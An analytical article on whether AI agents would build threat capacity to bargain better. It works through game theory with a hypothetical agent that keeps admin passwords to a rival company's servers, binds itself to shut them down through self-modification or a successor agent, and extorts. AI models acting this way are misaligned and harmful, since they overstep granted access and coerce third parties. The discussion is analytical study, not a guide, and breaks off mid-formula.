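# Would Advanced AI Agents Build the Capacity to Threaten in Order to Bargain Better?

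## What threat capacity is, and how the question arose

Threat capacity is the ability to impose a loss on a counterpart if negotiations fail, whether or not its holder ever uses it. A nuclear arsenal is a familiar example, and a ransomware gang's control of a company's files is a newer one. Game theorists have studied since the 1950s how the power to hurt changes the terms of a deal. More recently, a small group of researchers has begun to ask how advanced AI agents would use such power when they negotiate. That depends first on whether the agents would deliberately acquire it.

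Suppose two companies jointly lease a cluster of processors. Each has an AI agent, a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, and the two agents negotiate every week over who gets which hours. If they cannot agree, the operator gives each company a small guaranteed slot and leaves the rest of the cluster idle, so both sides prefer almost any schedule to none. Agent A also has an administrator's password for the separate servers on which the other company runs its business, and could shut them down within a minute. Agent A would gain nothing from the shutdown itself. But a failed negotiation might now harm Agent B's company far more than idle processors would, and if Agent B knows this, it has a reason to accept worse hours.

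### What the agents bring to the table

The weekly talks are bargaining in the broad sense used by the economist Thomas Schelling in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He included wage and tariff negotiations as well as tacit bargaining, such as taking the right of way from a taxi. He focused on the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal, and nothing in the situation itself determines which one they reach. Anthony DiGiovanni's June 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies the same broad sense to AI systems. His examples range from algorithmic trading and lawsuits to diplomacy between national AI projects, and his list of things AIs might bargain over includes the division of computing capacity among its stakeholders.

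The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In the cluster case, it is the two small slots plus whatever Agent A would do to the other company's servers. Bargaining leverage is anything that moves the agreed terms in a party's favour, and a party can often gain it by shifting the disagreement point. Threat capacity is one way to do that, and it is easy to confuse with related concepts.

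Suppose Agent A arranges a standby contract with another data centre. The contract is an outside option, meaning something a party can obtain for itself without the counterpart. It raises what A's company gets if the talks fail and takes nothing away from B's. DiGiovanni uses the term more broadly, to include starting a conflict. The narrower sense separates standby contracts, which add usable capacity to the world, from stolen passwords, which add only a danger.

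Agent B could protect itself by changing the passwords or keeping copies of its services on machines that Agent A cannot reach. This would also improve B's terms by reducing the loss that A can inflict, but it would not give B the power to hurt anyone.

General resources such as money and processors help with nearly every project, including sitting out a stalemate, but an agent can also use them to acquire weapons. An agent has latent capacity if it could build threat capacity quickly but has not done so, for example if it could spend an afternoon writing a tool that disables servers. This blurs the boundary of threat capacity, because any skilled system with money to spend has some latent capacity, even if it did not set out to acquire any.

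The line between a threat and an ordinary refusal to deal can also blur. If Agent A walks away from the negotiation, Agent B's company still loses a good schedule. A rough test is whether the target would have been better off had it never met the counterpart. A company whose servers go down would have been better off, but one that only fails to get a favourable schedule would not. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis published on a website about risks of large-scale suffering, grants that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same basic payoff structure, but points to a practical difference in what follows a deal. A successful trade encourages others to offer trades, whereas giving in to an extortionist encourages others to try extortion, so paying a $10,000 demand may end up costing the target much more than $10,000.

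### Why a threat needs more than the means

Holding the password does not make Agent A's threat believable. Suppose A demands all the daytime hours and B refuses. Shutting down the servers would then gain A nothing and might bring a lawsuit. B can work this out when it first hears the demand, so it refuses. Jesse Clifton (2020) sets out this reasoning in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* and concludes that the threat fails in a single encounter between rational agents, because carrying it out would hurt the threatener when it can no longer influence the target.

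A threat is credible if its target has reason to believe it would be carried out, and Clifton describes several ways this can happen. An agent that negotiates repeatedly can build a record of carrying out its threats. People are also known to punish others even when it leaves them worse off. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Players typically refuse unfair splits. Clifton thinks AI systems might do the same if humans take part in their decisions, or if training alongside other agents gives them humanlike rules of thumb.

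The remaining way is commitment, a step that binds an agent to a later action. Schelling's example is a man who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. The seller can then take $16,000 or keep the house. Commitment can therefore produce leverage without any threat capacity. Combined with threat capacity, it supplies what the password lacks. Agent A could give the password to a program that shuts down the servers at noon unless a signed schedule has arrived, and set it up so that A itself cannot stop it.

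A threat can also be credible when the agent making it can't carry it out. If Agent B wrongly believes that A holds the password, B may still concede. An agent that wants leverage can therefore invest in the ability to do harm, in appearing to have that ability, or in committing itself to using it.

### Cyber, economic and physical capacity

*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy*, an essay on the ethics of threats between states, uses a definition in which a threat signals an intention to hurt somebody "physically, economically or otherwise" unless they comply. It adds that actions can signal this as well as words can, as when a state moves troops to a border. For AI agents, "otherwise" largely means cyber capacity, which is the natural place to start because a software agent can acquire it without a body or a factory.

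The password in the cluster case is a form of cyber capacity, as is malicious software already installed on a rival's machines. Cyber capacity is unusual in that its holder can often undo the damage, and extortion depends on this. A ransomware gang sells the return of the files, so its victims have to believe they will get the files back if they pay.

Economic threat capacity works through markets and contracts. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling lists strikes, boycotts and price wars among the threats of damage that bargaining can involve. An AI agent that sets prices for a large retailer could hold a smaller rival to an agreement by being ready to sell below cost in the rival's only market. Causing such harm usually costs the threatener money too. Economic threats are also the closest to a plain refusal to deal. A supplier that withdraws its service is only walking away, unless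 it first spent years making the customer unable to manage without it.

Physical capacity covers weapons and control over machinery or power supply. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. The country's missiles gave it the capacity to threaten, and Perimeter committed it to carrying out the threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate how a credible commitment can become dangerous, because Perimeter, once triggered, would have left little chance to call off the launch. The paper also suggests that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent if their users could attach credible threats to complicated demands.

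Some cases fit more than one kind. Blackmail over private information, which Hammond and colleagues expect AI surveillance tools to make possible, may begin with a cyber intrusion and end with the victim losing a job or a marriage.

### Whose agents

The question covers agents that pursue goals of their own, which their makers may never have intended, and agents that act for a principal, meaning the company, state or person on whose behalf they negotiate. In the cluster case, the problem arises even if both agents are perfectly loyal, because the companies themselves want different things. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with the people they serve does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. Clifton also includes humans who do their own bargaining using narrow but powerful AI tools.

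The distinction affects who decides to acquire the capacity. A company might order its agent to keep the password. An agent might keep it without being told to, because it would help get the good schedule its company asked for. Or a system with its own aims might collect passwords for negotiations its makers don't know about. DiGiovanni's list of possible subjects for bargaining includes payment for AIs' labour and for promises not to sabotage alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

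Delegation can make a threat more effective. Schelling observed that a negotiator who cannot change their instructions is in a stronger position than a principal who is free to give way, provided the other side can see the instructions. He also noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private motorist, because it has to protect its reputation for future accidents. Hammond and colleagues apply the first point to AI, suggesting that some commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

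All of this is uncertain because the theory assumes agents that calculate. Clifton warns that systems whose decisions involve humans, or that are produced by opaque training, may instead follow a messy set of rules of thumb. Schelling said his own assumption of rational behaviour might yield either a good approximation of reality or a caricature.

### Two literatures

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) extended his earlier analysis of bargaining to include threats. In his model, the players first choose what they will do if the talks fail, then bargain knowing those choices. Economists now call this bargaining with endogenous threats, because the threats come from the players' own decisions and not from the circumstances. The model left a problem with enforcing threats, the same one that Agent A meets when B calls its bluff. More than sixty years later,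 Abreu and Pearce (2015) were still working to give Nash's solution a firmer footing. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, they found that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties meet repeatedly.

Schelling turned from the mathematics to tactics. In 1960 he defined strategy as exploiting potential force, and he pointed out that a successful strike may be one that never takes place. This is the core of the idea that weapons can improve a bargainer's terms without being used. But in the 1956 essay he denied that military potency or the ability to withstand losses always helps a bargainer, and in the book he asked whether too great a capacity for surprise attack might provoke the other side into striking first. That objection also applies to the prediction that AI agents would build up weapons to get better terms.

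In the AI literature, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their makers explicitly counteract them. His opening example is a robot built to play chess. He claimed that without special precautions, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, all to serve its goal of playing chess. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means.

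Nash's players choose among threats they already have, and none of them spends resources to obtain a new one. Omohundro's robot acquires new powers by breaking into other machines to use them, but it doesn't negotiate with anyone. Access that lets a system copy itself onto a rival's server would also let it shut the server down, so an agent that gathers resources as Omohundro describes may gain threat capacity as a by-product.

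Clifton's paper, a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, drew on both. It covers conflict between actors with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It cites Nash, Schelling and Omohundro, and proposes nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as case studies. The paper mostly discusses whether agents could make their threats believable, and says rather little about whether they would acquire the means to carry them out. It does raise the possibility of a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself to a threat before the other can, and mentions that a country might build a doomsday device to bind itself in this way.

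The pseudonymous writer Diffractor came closer to the question of investment in posts about dividing the gains from cooperation fairly, published on an online AI alignment forum. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, Diffractor noticed that one mathematically attractive rule gives everyone an incentive to invent ever nastier ways of hurting opponents, purely to influence negotiations. In the post's example, an agent gains an option that it does not care about but that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the rule, the agent can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor considered this a defect of the rule. The argument shows what ideal agents would have reason to build if they all accepted the same rule for dividing gains. It leaves open whether real systems would bargain that way.

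In a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and several dozen other contributors discuss coercion and extortion as forms that conflict between AI agents could take. Threats might target people directly or the AI systems that act for them, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources. The contributors warn that if offensive cyber capabilities improve faster than defences, extortion could become cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. This is a forecast based on capabilities, and the passage describes no case of one AI system extorting another.

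### The question

The question is whether an agent would spend resources or take risks to become able to do harm that it does not want to do. Because the agent does not want the harm, the question excludes cruelty, and also conquest, in which an agent takes what it wants by force without any agreement. The agent can therefore benefit only through negotiation, either by getting better terms or by protecting itself from someone else's demands, since the same weapon can be used to extort and to deter. The resources may be money or computing time, and the risks include discovery and the loss of a partner's trust.

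An agent can also keep a capacity to threaten that it did not seek. Agent A may not have stolen the password, because the other company's technicians might have given it to Agent A last year for joint maintenance work and then forgotten about it. The question is then whether Agent A would hand the password back, if asked, before the next round of talks.

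## How the ability to harm changes a negotiated settlement

To calculate what the password in the cluster case is worth to the agent that holds it, suppose a good weekly schedule is worth 100 units to Agents A and B together, on top of their small guaranteed slots. They can divide the 100 units in any proportion because one can pay the other for hours. If the talks fail, Agent A gets d1 and Agent B gets d2, which together make up the disagreement point. Without threats, both are zero.

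### The split-the-surplus rule

An agreement adds 100 − d1 − d2 to what the agents would have had without one. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each agent gets its disagreement payoff plus half of that addition, so agent 1 receives

d1 + (100 − d1 − d2)/2 = 50 + (d1 − d2)/2

and agent 2 receives 50 + (d2 − d1)/2. The settlement depends only on the gap between d1 and d2. If a failed negotiation would cost both sides an extra 20, the terms would stay at 50 each. Agent 1 can gain 10 by arranging a standby contract that raises d1 by 20, and it can gain the same 10 by finding a way to lower d2 by 20.

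Several theories of bargaining support the rule. Nash's first bargaining solution, from 1950, selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. When the two shares must add up to 100, that product is largest when the gains are equal. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) notes that all the standard solutions that treat the two sides alike give the same answer here, as do models in which sides with equal costs of delay take turns making offers. This holds only if the sides can trade payoffs one for one and are indifferent to risk. Otherwise the solutions give different answers, and a side gains much less from threats under some than under others.

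### What a believed threat is worth

Now suppose that agent 1 can impose a loss L on agent 2 if the talks fail, at a cost c to itself, and that agent 2 believes it would do so. Then d1 is −c, d2 is −L, and agent 1 receives 50 + (L − c)/2. A deal avoids both L and c, but agent 1 bears k, the cost of building the capacity, whether or not there is a deal. Building is therefore worthwhile when (L − c)/2 is greater than k.

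Suppose the shutdown would cost agent 2's company 40 and agent 1 would lose 10 in legal trouble, while the password costs 5 to obtain. If only agent 1 builds, it negotiates a share of 65 and keeps 60 after paying for the password. Agent 2 gets 35. If both build, a failed negotiation would cost each of them 50, with 40 from damage and 10 from striking back. These losses are equal again, so each negotiates 50 and keeps 45. The table gives the payoffs after building costs, with agent 1's first.

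| | Agent 2 does not build | Agent 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does not build | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
| Agent 1 builds | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

Agent 1 does better by building the capacity to threaten whether or not agent 2 does. It gets 60 instead of 50 if agent 2 doesn't build, and 45 instead of 35 if agent 2 does. The same is true of agent 2. If both build, they get 45 each, when they could have had 50 each by leaving the passwords alone. Neither agent shuts down any servers, so their whole loss is the 10 units they together spent on acquiring the means to do so.

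This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. A binding promise not to build would solve it, if the agents could make one. Skaperdas assumes they cannot, and in his model they arm before any bargaining starts.

Agent 1's gain from its threat, (L − c)/2, does not depend on the size of the prize. It gains 15 whether the agents are dividing 100 units or 10, so the same password could improve its terms in negotiations about different things. If it could reuse the password every week, it would give up the 5 units once and gain the 15 each week.

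Under this formula, agent 2's share can also fall below zero. If the shutdown would cost agent 2's company 200 instead of 40, agent 1 would receive 145. Agent 2 would give up the entire schedule and pay another 45, so it would have been better off if the two had never met. This happens whenever L − c exceeds the value of whatever the two sides are negotiating about. The amount agent 1 receives then depends more on how much harm it can threaten than on the value of the cluster.

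Arming usually comes in degrees, and Skaperdas models it that way. Two sides choose how much to spend on arms, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total spending. They then either fight or settle. If the prize is 100 and a war would destroy 40 of it, then under the split-the-surplus rule each side spends 15 on arms, settles for 50, and ends up with 35. They would have spent the same amount if they had expected to fight, so settling saves the 40 that a war would destroy but none of the 30 spent on arms.

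The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that states live with something similar. He writes that peace may require military establishments that are "both costly and unused", but that these are still useful because leaders use them indirectly, in the background of negotiations.

### Nash's variable threats

The table assumes that an agent with the password would threaten to use it, but an agent might have several possible threats and would have to choose among them. Nash's 1953 model includes that choice as part of the game. As Abreu and Pearce (2007) describe it in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, the model has two stages. In stage 1, the players independently choose threats, which determine the disagreement point. In stage 2, they divide the gains from that point according to Nash's 1950 solution.

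If payments are possible, a player in this game chooses the threat that makes the gap between d1 and d2 most favourable to it, regardless of what it would prefer to do if negotiation failed. After a breakdown, agent 1 would rather do nothing and lose nothing than shut down the servers and lose 10. In stage 1 it still chooses the shutdown, because agent 2 would lose 40, 30 more than agent 1. It would choose the shutdown even if its own loss were 39.

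Whatever one player gains through its choice of threat, the other loses. Nash showed that such a contest has an equilibrium, a pair of threats where neither player would gain by changing its own threat alone. He also showed that every equilibrium leads to the same payoffs, so the theory predicts a single division between the players. Investment adds an earlier stage, in which the players spend resources to make new threats available. The table of building decisions is a very small version of that stage.

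### The cooperative-competitive value

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Adam Kalai of Microsoft Research and the game theorist Ehud Kalai give a simple way to calculate the settlement. They split any two-player game where the players can pay each other into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, is the best average the two could achieve together, plus that player's payoff in the competitive part when both play it as well as possible.

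In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

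The vendors' highest combined profit is $680, with vendor 1 alone at the beach, so the cooperative part gives each of them $340. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns $200 more than vendor 2. Half of that difference, $100, is added to vendor 1's share and subtracted from vendor 2's, which makes their CoCo values $440 and $240. Vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600, and pays vendor 2 $160 to stay at the airport. The split-the-surplus formula gives the same values if the disagreement point is both vendors at the beach, earning $300 and $100.

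Vendor 2's implied threat does not seem sinister, since it is only to sell hot dogs at the beach, which vendor 2 would do anyway without a deal. But suppose vendor 2 acquires a way to spoil $200 worth of vendor 1's stock at no cost to itself. Vendor 1's lead in the competitive part disappears, and the CoCo value gives each vendor $340. Vendor 2 gains $100 a day from an act it never carries out, and vendor 1 still serves every customer at the beach.

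The $500 demand in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* comes from the same calculation, (L − c)/2, where L is the $1,000 harm and c is zero.

Threats have the same kind of influence in larger groups. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) gives a formula for any number of players who can share information selectively and threaten one another. For two players, the formula matches the CoCo value. An earlier version (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) starts from the axiom that all players receive the same amount if no group has an effective threat.

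These results do not predict how people or machines will negotiate. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), the longer treatment, addresses much of its discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome, and explicitly does not present the value as a description of actual behavior. It also assumes binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. On this account, an agent would have reason to build threat capacity only if it expected its counterpart, or an arbitrator, to divide gains in roughly this way.

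Kalai and Kalai show that the CoCo value is the only value that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that giving a player another action can never lower that player's share. They defend it as natural for an arbitrator, who should reward players for revealing more options, or at least not punish them. Diffractor thinks this is the axiom to give up, and illustrates the point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If a car came without a steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, a sensible opponent would swerve. If the driver then gets a steering wheel, the opponent will demand that he swerve some of the time, so the extra option leaves the driver worse off.

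You might pay a lot to someone who is bound to hurt you through bad luck, but that is no reason to pay someone who could choose not to hurt you. The CoCo value treats the two cases alike because it assumes that players will carry out their threats.

### When the target does not believe the threat

Nash's theory also assumes that players can commit to their threats. Kalai and Kalai quote the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, who in 1972 defined bargaining with variable threats as a situation in which each player can choose a retaliatory strategy and "can commit himself to use this strategy". The results are very different if players can't make that commitment.

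Suppose agent 1 and agent 2 will meet only once, and agent 1 demands 65. If agent 2 refuses, agent 1 could shut down the servers and lose 10, or do nothing and lose nothing, so agent 2 expects it to do nothing. A failed negotiation would then leave both sides at zero, just as if the password did not exist, so agent 2 holds out for 50.

Clifton notes that a one-shot threat is not subgame perfect if carrying it out would hurt the threatener. Subgame perfection requires a player's plan to be the best choice at every point where the player might have to act, including points the game never reaches.

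Agent 1 has still spent 5 on the password, so it ends up with 45 while agent 2 gets 50. An agent now loses 5 by building, whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma in the table disappears. Two agents that reason this way, and know that the other does too, would build nothing.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Slantchev holds that a military threat succeeds only if the opponent thinks the threatener is sufficiently likely to resort to violence and finds the prospect of fighting sufficiently unpleasant compared with the concession. Suppose agent 2 thinks there is a probability q that agent 1 would carry out the shutdown, and agent 1 knows this. The threat then adds q(L − c)/2 to agent 1's share. With the same numbers as before, building is worthwhile if q is greater than one third and a loss if q is smaller, so an agent doesn't need to be certain of being believed.

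Diffractor finds the CoCo value's disagreement point suspicious for a related reason. Each player picks a fallback it would not otherwise want, only because it expects the other to give in. If negotiations sometimes failed, the players would wish they had committed to something else.

### How a threat becomes believable

A binding commitment would give agent 1 a reason to carry out its threat in the last step of the one-shot game. Like Schelling's house buyer, agent 1 could deposit 15 units with a third party and forfeit them if the talks fail and the servers stay up. After a breakdown, it would lose 10 units by shutting the servers down and 15 by leaving them up, so the threat would be believable. If agent 2 gives in, agent 1 gets its deposit back and loses almost nothing by having made the commitment.

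Human institutions put some limits on people's ability to commit to threats. Clifton notes that the law typically doesn't let people publicly ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat, and asks how different societies would be if people could commit themselves to anything.

Repeated bargaining can also make threats credible, without a third party. Suppose the weekly talks have just failed for the first time. Agent 1 would lose 10 this week by carrying out the shutdown. If doing so convinced agent 2 to take later threats seriously, agent 1 would gain 15 in every following week, more than recovering its loss by the next round. Agent 2 also has reason to care about its reputation, because an agent known never to give in has little to fear from such demands.

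Abreu and Pearce (2007) analyze bargaining in which both sides can build reputations. Until the two players sign a contract, each one's actions affect the other's payoffs. There is a small chance that either player is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed strategy. In the simplest case, a stubborn player always demands the same amount, never accepts less, and keeps taking the same action while it waits. A calculating player can pretend to be stubborn, and the two then wait to see who gives way first. As the chance of real stubbornness approaches zero, a player can guarantee itself almost exactly the share that Nash's theory assigns to it by demanding that share in every round and carrying out the threat that the theory recommends while it waits.

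This result gives Nash's prediction a much firmer basis because it doesn't require assuming that players can bind themselves. Agent 1 would now keep the servers down during the talks until somebody conceded, rather than hold a shutdown in reserve in case the talks failed. The result depends on enforceable contracts. In repeated interactions without them, a wide range of divisions remains possible even when players can build reputations, and the theory no longer predicts which one will occur.

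A threat also becomes believable if carrying it out would be profitable. Suppose agent 1 could shut down the other company's servers and also copy its customer records, then sell the records for more than the attack would cost. If the talks failed, it would attack even without a prior commitment to do so. If it made a net gain of 10, c would be −10, and its share would rise to 75. The armed sides in Skaperdas's model are in a similar position, because each has a chance of winning the prize if they fight. So are the hot-dog vendors when they both head for the beach. A low c therefore helps a threatener in two ways, by widening the gap between the two disagreement payoffs and by making the threat more believable.

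Spending on capacity can itself persuade an opponent. Slantchev argues that physical measures such as mobilising troops can establish an intention to fight and convince the opponent of it. Token measures are not enough, and powerful states may have to mobilise far more force than the issue seems to deserve, which raises k considerably. Having to mobilise so much may also lead a government to decide that fighting is easier than threatening, and to use the capacity it built for bargaining.

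### What AI agents might add

Human negotiators who want to be unable to back down have to rely on something outside themselves, such as a deposit, a reputation or a client who has forbidden concessions. Clifton suggests that AI systems might be able to modify themselves instead. An agent could rewrite its own decision procedure so that, if a negotiation failed, it would shut down the servers without reconsidering, even though it would once have preferred to do nothing.

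Delegating to a successor would have a similar effect. The program that shuts down the servers at noon could be an agent with no other goal. The shutdown would achieve the successor's goal, so it would not be tempted to hold back. The company that agent 1 represents would still face the legal trouble. Schelling's negotiator with fixed instructions has much the same advantage, but an agent that could write successors would not need to find a suitable person or persuade the other side that the instructions were real.

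The other side would still have to know about the change. As Clifton puts it, a driver in a game of Chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the opponent can't see it happen. Self-modification is harder to see, and an agent might falsely claim to have done it. AI systems also lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, that can make a person's costly threat convincing. Clifton therefore leaves open whether AI will make credibility easier or harder to achieve. Much depends on whether agents can inspect one another's source code.

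If commitment does become easy, agents might carry out their threats, which nobody does in the 100-unit example. In Nash's game the players commit only to what they will do if talks fail and stay flexible about the division. An agent that modifies itself might also commit to a demand. Suppose both agents have the password and, before learning what the other has done, each binds itself to shut down the other's servers unless it receives 65. The demands total 130, but there are only 100 units to divide, so both agents carry out the shutdowns and each loses 50.

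The target of a threat can also commit itself to refusing. In one of Clifton's examples, a target that gives in loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat and the target refuses, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. The game has one equilibrium in which the threatener threatens and the target pays, and another in which the target would refuse and the threatener leaves it alone. If each side acts on the equilibrium it prefers, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out.

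Clifton sketches a more careful kind of commitment that might avoid this. Each agent would commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refused a particular division, one that both would prefer to the gamble of committing blindly. If both used the same rule to work out that division, neither would have to carry out its threat. Clifton calls this mechanism brittle because it fails if the agents use different rules or estimate each other's payoffs slightly differently. If agent 1 calculated that it was due 55 and agent 2 calculated that it was due 50, they would shut down each other's servers over a difference of 5.

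## How the rule for dividing gains rewards or discourages threats

In the cluster case, the password is worth 15 units to agent 1 because it moves the disagreement point, and the agents split the surplus over that point equally. Under a different rule, the same password could be worth much less. Economists have mostly judged such rules by how reasonable their axioms look. When the prize and the disagreement point are both fixed, they have little other basis for comparing rules, because any change of rule that helps one side hurts the other. But if the parties can spend resources to move the disagreement point, they will spend more under some rules than others, and a bad rule can leave both sides worse off.

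### Guns first, then a division

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares rules on this basis by modelling two parties who both claim a piece of land. Each also has some undisputed land and a fixed amount of labour. The parties first decide how much labour to turn into guns and how much to use for farming. They can't sign a contract that limits guns or turn guns back into labour.

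If the parties fought, the winner would take all the disputed land. A party's chance of winning rises with its own guns and falls with the other's. Its disagreement payoff is the harvest it could expect from fighting. In Nash's 1953 model, threats change only how the players divide a fixed set of gains. Here the guns also shrink the total harvest, because labour used to make guns produces no harvest.

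Fighting destroys nothing in this model, but both parties still prefer to settle because each extra field adds less to the harvest than the one before. Half the land for certain is therefore better than an even chance of all or none, and both parties prefer many possible divisions to a fight. A party's ideal payoff is what it would harvest from the division that leaves the other just enough land to keep it from fighting. Once they have their guns, the parties divide the land by a rule that both knew in advance.

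Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules. If U is a side's disagreement payoff, V its payoff from the settlement and W its ideal payoff, the rules are:

- Split-the-surplus: equal gains, as before, so V1 − U1 = V2 − U2.
- Equal sacrifice: both sides fall short of their ideal payoffs by the same amount, so W1 − V1 = W2 − V2.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: both sides get the same fraction of the largest gain they could have made, so (V1 − U1)/(W1 − U1) = (V2 − U2)/(W2 − U2).

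A made-up example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose the parties can reach any pair of payoffs whose squares add up to 10,000, such as 100 and 0, 80 and 60, or about 71 each. If their disagreement payoffs are equal, all three rules give them about 71 each. If party 1 has more guns, so that a fight would give it 60 and party 2 only 20, their ideal payoffs are about 98 and 80.

| Rule | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets |
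|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 79 | 61 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 83 | 56 |
| Split-the-surplus | 88 | 48 |

Agent 1's lead in guns is worth about 8 units under equal sacrifice and 17 under split-the-surplus. This difference depends on the shape of the curve. In the cluster case, the agents can pay each other, so each unit one gives up goes to the other, and all three rules give agent 1 the same 65.

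### Why equal sacrifice wastes least

Suppose the two parties start with identical land and labour. In equilibrium they build the same number of guns and each gets half of the disputed land, whichever rule they use. But the rules differ in how much extra land a party could get by building one more gun than its rival, and each party builds until another gun is no longer worth the lost harvest. Anbarci and colleagues prove that the parties build the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai-Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Since each party gets half of the land under every rule, building fewer guns leaves both with more food, so both are best off under equal sacrifice.

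Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly strengthens its owner's claim, while the harvest lost by making it comes out of a surplus that both sides share. Under equal sacrifice, the lost harvest lowers the owner's ideal payoff and so weakens its claim. The gun still helps a little, because a weaker opponent would accept less land, which raises the owner's ideal payoff. But the owner's ideal division already gives it most of the land, so a bit more is worth little to it. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the incentive to make guns is a weighted average of the incentives under the other two rules.

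Parties still arm somewhat under the equal-sacrifice rule, and the proof of the ranking of the rules covers only identical parties. When Anbarci and colleagues simulated unequal parties, the ranking held for moderate differences. With large differences, the two sides sometimes preferred different rules, but neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever the best for both.

They connect this to a familiar kind of hypocrisy. Article 9 of the Japanese constitution renounces the threat of force, and diplomats routinely condemn threats, yet nearly every state arms itself. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that the condemnations may still be useful. If the condemnations sustain a norm that weapons should have little influence on settlements, everyone has less reason to buy weapons.

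### Secure property and gains from trade

*Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) uses a simpler model, in which a single number, b, represents the strength of that norm. Two sides have a joint income Y. Courts, police or treaties secure a fraction r of it, and the sides contest the rest. If they settle, they divide a fraction b of the contested income in proportion to their arms and split the remainder equally. Arms determine the whole division when b is 1 and have no effect on it when b is 0, as in what Schelling called a "cross-my-heart" society, where people always keep their promises. Each side spends b(1 − r)Y/4 on arms.

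If Y is 100, none of it is secure, and a fight would destroy 40, the standard bargaining solutions correspond to a b of 0.6. Each side then spends 15, as in the Skaperdas example in the previous section. If courts secured half the income, each would spend 7.5. Garfinkel and colleagues give the example of France and Germany, whose armies repeatedly confronted each other across the border in the four decades before the First World War. After the Second World War, joint institutions that began with coal and steel left them less and less to fight over.

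The two sides generally underinvest in this kind of governance because each bears the burden of its own investment while both benefit. A strong norm against threats also weakens their motive to invest, because it leaves less arming to prevent.

In this model, weapons can win only the contested income, so protecting that income makes them less useful. The password is different because Agent 1 would use it to harm servers that have nothing to do with the schedule. Guaranteeing each company half of the cluster would therefore not reduce Agent 1's gain. To reduce it, governance would have to protect the servers themselves.

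Trade can also remove the reason to arm, at least under some rules. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that contest a resource from which each produces a different good. Both benefit from having both goods, and a war would stop them trading. The paper compares the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice rules with Nash bargaining (Nash, 1950).

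If trade at least doubles what a country can get from its share of the resource, the equal-sacrifice rule supports peace without arms. The country would not want the whole resource, because its partner would then have nothing to sell. Its ideal payoff therefore doesn't depend on how little the other side would accept, and arming can't change it.

Split-the-surplus can support an unarmed peace too, but only when trade multiplies output by between two and four, and an armed peace is also an equilibrium in that range. Above four, the unarmed peace breaks down because the rule leaves an unarmed country with a good part of the resource, so its rival can arm, take a larger share and still have a trading partner. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming. When trade less than doubles output, all three rules lead to some arming, and equal sacrifice is the best for both countries while split-the-surplus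 is the worst.

Both countries do better under any of these rules than in a war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that this may not hold over a longer period, because a country that won a war might never have to arm against that rival again.

### Threat sensitivity in the cluster case

These models are too elaborate to apply directly to the two agents, but a single number can stand in for the rule. Let λ be the threat sensitivity of the division, from 0, where the disagreement point has no effect, to 1, where it has its full effect under split-the-surplus. If only agent 1 has the password, it receives

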